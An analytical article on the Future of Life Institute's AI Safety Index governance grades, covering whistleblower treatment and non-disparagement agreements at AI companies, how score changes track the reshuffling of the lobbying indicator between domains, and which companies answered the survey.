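Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir in 2025. Meta invoked a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement and obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator, a private judge used instead of a court. The order restricted her from making disparaging statements. Meta said the order didn't prevent her from speaking to Congress, and she testified before the Senate that Meta had cooperated with China's government and misled lawmakers.

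The dispute continued after the July 2025 edition. Wynn-Williams sued Meta in June 2026, accusing the company of trying to silence her (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Meta executive sues over attempt to silence her ‘Careless People’ memoir*). She later asked a federal judge to throw out the arbitrator's order. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

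The evidence against Meta goes well beyond one former executive. A judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' rights, ruled in 2024 that Meta's severance agreements from its 2022 layoffs were illegal. Meta had required more than 7,000 people to accept overly broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in exchange for extra severance pay. Meta also fired about 20 employees for leaking details of internal meetings. The firings may have discouraged whistleblowers, but they don't prove that any of the 20 was one.

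#### Anthropic

The only entry for Anthropic concerns its severance agreements. In mid-2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on an online forum that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in these agreements. He said this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing the terms. Former employees who had signed could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

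McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity. This is an important difference from OpenAI, because an employee who refuses to sign a severance agreement gives up a new payment rather than equity they have already earned. But the two companies' practices had something in common, as McCandlish said in a follow-up that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. FLI's staff left this out of their summary. In the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes the statement as a public renunciation of the practice and finds no later reports of retaliation at Anthropic.

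#### Are these records comparable?

FLI notes that the records of Google and Meta cover each company as a whole, not just Google DeepMind or the teams behind Llama, Meta's family of AI models. Google's record goes back to 2019 and Meta's to 2020. The only Google entry on DeepMind is about co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, whom the company put on leave in 2019 after an internal inquiry into bullying. Meta's best-known whistleblowers mostly raised concerns about social media, such as its effects on teenagers.

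Including the wider company is reasonable because a DeepMind employee is covered by Alphabet's code of conduct and may remember what happened to Gebru. But a large company with a long history has had more opportunities to mistreat someone, and journalists watch it closely. FLI found no cases at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, which could reflect good treatment, a short history or a lack of reporting.

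FLI told reviewers to count evidence from the past two years twice. This should have reduced the weight of Google's record, because nearly all of it was older. OpenAI's entries were all recent, including the restrictive agreements and their removal. FLI doesn't say whether reviewers followed the instruction. Its summary mentions past retaliation at Google DeepMind and Meta without distinguishing old cases from new ones.

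### Why did Anthropic and Meta get such different grades?

Anthropic's and Meta's whistleblowing policies were in the same transparency tier and had the same quality score, but Anthropic scored 3.7 for governance and Meta 0.85. If reviewers accepted these FLI findings, the whole 2.85-point gap must come from track record, company structure and lobbying.

Reviewers can't have reached that result by counting all five indicators equally. With two indicators tied, the other three would have to differ by an average of 4.75 points on a scale only 4.3 points long. Even if Anthropic deserved an A+ and Meta an F on all three, those indicators would need about two-thirds of the total weight, leaving at most a third for the quality and transparency of the policies. Reviewers may not have calculated weights explicitly, but their grades imply something close to this.

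A comparison with xAI suggests that Meta's poor track record explains at most about 1.0 of the 2.85 points between Meta and Anthropic. xAI's policy scored 2.32, close to the other two, and FLI found no whistleblowing cases there. Anthropic still beat xAI by 1.85 points, so most of that lead probably came from structure and lobbying. xAI beat Meta by 1.0, helped by its lack of whistleblowing cases but also by Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 and xAI's supposed status as a benefit corporation. The estimate assumes that reviewers judged xAI's lack of cases about as favourably as Anthropic's record, but they may have given Anthropic extra credit for changing its contracts.

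OpenAI had the only full public whistleblowing policy and the highest quality score, yet it finished two points behind Anthropic. Anthropic received an A- with a policy that outsiders couldn't read and that scored 2.44 out of 10 on the available evidence. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to publish the policy.

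## How did the grades change from 2024, and how did the companies respond?

Anthropic's and xAI's governance scores each rose by 1.28 points between December 2024 and July 2025, which is more than a full letter grade. Google DeepMind's score was the only one to fall.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.42 (C+) | 3.7 (A-) | +1.28 |
| xAI | 0.57 (F) | 1.85 (C-) | +1.28 |
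| OpenAI | 1.43 (D+) | 1.7 (C-) | +0.27 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.18 (D) | 1.35 (D+) | +0.17 |
| Meta | 0.80 (D-) | 0.85 (D-) | +0.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.68 (D+) | 1.0 (D) | −0.68 |

DeepSeek has no earlier grade, because FLI first included it in July 2025.

### Why the two sets of grades are hard to compare

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the name of the governance domain but changed most of what it covered. In December 2024, the domain had ten indicators: company structure, the board of directors, leadership, partnerships, internal review, the mission statement, whistleblower protection (including non-disparagement agreements), compliance with public commitments, military uses and terms of service. One of those ten indicators covered whistleblowing, compared with three of five in July 2025. FLI also moved its lobbying indicator from the Transparency & Communication domain to governance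 for the July edition.

xAI's rise probably owes a lot to these changes. Reviewers had criticised the company in December 2024 for having no internal review board for important release decisions and for publishing no substantial risk assessments. Neither topic had its own indicator in the July governance domain. Reviewers had also already praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, but under Transparency & Communication, where xAI had the highest score of the six companies (2.23). In July the same support counted towards governance instead. Its legal structure can't explain the improvement, since both panels believed that xAI was still a benefit corporation. xAI may have gained something by describing its whistleblowing policy in the July survey, but its score more than tripled in seven months without any obvious reform.

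The same changes hurt Google DeepMind. In December 2024 reviewers gave it credit for its stated mission and commitment to safety frameworks. The July domain had no indicator for either, and it included Google's lobbying against AI laws. Some of that lobbying was new, such as Google's support for preemption in 2025, but in the first edition reviewers had already criticised its opposition to SB 1047 and the EU AI Act.

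The panel also changed. At least four reviewers graded every domain in December 2024, while as few as two may have graded governance in July 2025.

### What happened when lobbying moved out again?

In December 2025, FLI moved lobbying to the Information Sharing domain, leaving governance with company structure and the three whistleblowing indicators. The December grades are therefore a useful test of how much lobbying had affected the July 2025 grades. FLI also added Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, to the index, and in July 2026 it added the French developer Mistral.

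| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.7 (A-) | 2.82 (B-) | −0.88 | B |
| OpenAI | 1.7 (C-) | 2.54 (C+) | +0.84 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (D) | 1.80 (C-) | +0.80 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 1.34 (D+) | – | D- |
| Meta | 0.85 (D-) | 1.28 (D) | +0.43 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.85 (C-) | 1.20 (D) | −0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.35 (D+) | 1.14 (D) | −0.21 | F |
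| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 1.35 (D+) | 1.08 (D) | −0.27 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Grades fell the most for Anthropic and xAI, the two companies that reviewers had praised for their positions on AI laws. They rose for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which reviewers had criticised for lobbying, and changed much less for DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which had no lobbying record.

The pattern is clearer in the average scores of the praised and criticised companies:

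| Edition | Lobbying in the governance domain? | Anthropic and xAI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | No | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| July 2025 | Yes | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | No | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The gap was large when the domain included lobbying and small both before and after, as we would expect if lobbying had a large effect on the July grades.

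Anthropic's fall is especially hard to explain any other way. Its score dropped by 0.88, even though the Future of Life Institute wrote in December 2025 that Anthropic had improved its governance by sharing more details about its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish a version soon.

Scores in the Information Sharing domain provide some further support. When FLI added lobbying to that domain, Google DeepMind fell from a B to a C and Meta from a D to a D-. FLI cited lobbying as a reason for Meta's low score and for marking OpenAI down. But OpenAI kept its B and xAI slipped from a C+ to a C, so the pattern is less consistent than in governance. FLI also added three other indicators to the domain.

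#### Why this isn't proof

Several companies' evidence changed at the same time:

- **xAI:** FLI's staff had now recorded that the company gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024.
- **OpenAI:** The company had finished its restructuring, and one reviewer considered the result "far better than expected" because the nonprofit kept significant control.
- **Google DeepMind:** It had answered the survey, and its detailed answers earned it the highest rating for the quality of its whistleblowing policy.

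Meta's rise has no such obvious explanation, as it hadn't answered the survey or published its policy.

Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also joined the review panel. FLI still didn't name the governance graders, but their number almost certainly changed. The July scores fit two, four or six graders, and none of those numbers could produce OpenAI's December score of 2.54. Five graders could have produced all eight December scores. As before, this assumes that each grader scored every company.

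These changes make it impossible to calculate how many points lobbying was worth. But they could explain the whole pattern only if they closely matched the companies' lobbying records, so lobbying probably accounts for a good part of the pattern.

In December 2025, FLI said that keeping the indicators largely the same made it possible to track companies over time. The list of indicators had changed little, but moving the lobbying indicator to another domain made the governance grades much less comparable between editions. The move may also have reduced lobbying's influence on the overall score, because lobbying went from one of five indicators in its domain to one of ten.

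### The July 2026 grades

The July 2026 edition kept the same four governance indicators. The Future of Life Institute published only letter grades for each domain this time, so small changes are no longer visible. Anthropic's move from a B- to a B, for example, could be a gain of about 0.2 to 0.5 points.

Some of the changes reflect new evidence. OpenAI slipped to a C after it fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Reviewers cited the dismissal as a sign that the company's conduct didn't match its whistleblowing policy. They had similar concerns about Google DeepMind, where an engineer claims Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

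It is less clear why the grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek fell from a D+ in July 2025 to a D in December 2025 and an F in July 2026, since both companies' records stayed essentially blank. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret these records. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no known incidents.

FLI had also reworded its grade descriptions. In July 2025 an F meant "No meaningful accountability". By July 2026 it meant that a company had no credible accountability framework and that its governance was "absent or nominal", which better describes a company that discloses nothing. Two reviewers had left, including the governance specialist Jessica Newman. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, had joined.

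### What did the companies say, and who answered the survey?

Mistral came last overall in the July 2026 edition and criticised it, telling Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral lets customers download its models and add the safety controls they need, and it argued that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe would be a risk in itself.

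This is a reasonable objection to some of FLI's other domains, but it has little bearing on Mistral's F for governance, because a company can release open models and still protect its whistleblowers. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but FLI couldn't find a public copy of the policy. Publishing it would let outsiders scrutinise Mistral, as Mistral recommends they do with AI models.

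Answering the survey is a more common response than arguing with the grades, and participation has grown since the first edition.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
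| Meta | Public sources only | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |

"Public sources only" means that the company referred FLI to material it had already published instead of answering the questions.

FLI has sometimes overstated this progress. Its December 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". No more than four had answered before, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. In July 2026 Meta joined and xAI dropped out, so the total stayed at five even though FLI was now grading nine companies.

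Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that the higher participation "shows that they care". He leads FLI, which runs the survey, so he has an interest in saying this. Companies also have a simpler reason to take part, because answering improves their scores. In the first edition, FLI lowered a company's Transparency & Communication score by one grade step for not engaging with the survey. In later editions, participation is an indicator under Information Sharing. The answers can also raise a company's whistleblowing score by filling gaps that would otherwise count as 0. Participation therefore shows that companies care about their grades, but not necessarily that they have changed how they treat staff.

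Z.ai is the only company to have answered all four surveys, but it skipped the whistleblowing questions in both July 2025 and July 2026.

### Why did Anthropic publish its whistleblowing policy?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. That month AIWI launched a public campaign demanding the same. By 3 June 2026, when FLI finished collecting evidence for the next summer edition of the index, only Anthropic had followed the advice.

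FLI's ratings of the policies had nevertheless risen at four companies. The scores below are out of 10.

| Company | Policy quality, July 2025 | Policy quality, July 2026 | Full policy public by June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 5.6 | No |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Meta | 2.44 | 4.7 | No |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | No |

These increases don't all reflect better policies. Google DeepMind and Meta gave FLI no information in July 2025 but answered its survey in 2026, so some of their extra points probably reflect protections that already existed. OpenAI's increase is easier to interpret because its policy was public throughout and it issued a new version in January 2026. FLI gave the new version full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. No company had scored any points for feedback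 a year earlier.

Even the best policies remain weak on checking whether the system works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 0 on every item in that group, including staff training, outside certification and tracking what happens to reports.

After Anthropic published a better policy, its governance grade rose only slightly, from a B- in the previous edition to a B in July 2026. This was still below the A- it received in July 2025.

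#### The effect of California's SB 53

New legislation may also have caused these changes. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of the largest AI developers when they report dangers to the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it covers reports that a developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities seriously endanger the public by creating a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 contains similar rules.

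SB 53 appears to have changed the contents of companies' policies. OpenAI's new version is dated 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after the law took effect. Meta told FLI that it was developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the law's wording. The procedure would also allow anonymous reports. These changes are more likely a response to the legal duty than to FLI's grades.

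But SB 53 doesn't explain why Anthropic published its policy. The rules that FLI summarises require protections and a reporting channel, not publication, and Google DeepMind and Meta kept their full policies private. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions publishing the policy on a company's website only as one example of a healthy risk culture. xAI signed the part of the code that contains this example and still hasn't published its policy.

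The Index and AIWI's campaign fit Anthropic's decision better, since both called for exactly what it did. Anthropic's promise to publish also came within months of the July edition. The effects of the two can't be separated, partly because AIWI helped FLI research the whistleblowing indicators. However, neither persuaded Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so Anthropic must have already been more willing. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already included a commitment about whistleblowing, and the document it published is specifically about reporting breaches of that framework. Outside pressure may have mainly helped turn an existing commitment into a public document.

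The Index can't take credit for OpenAI's decision to publish, which came two months before the first edition.
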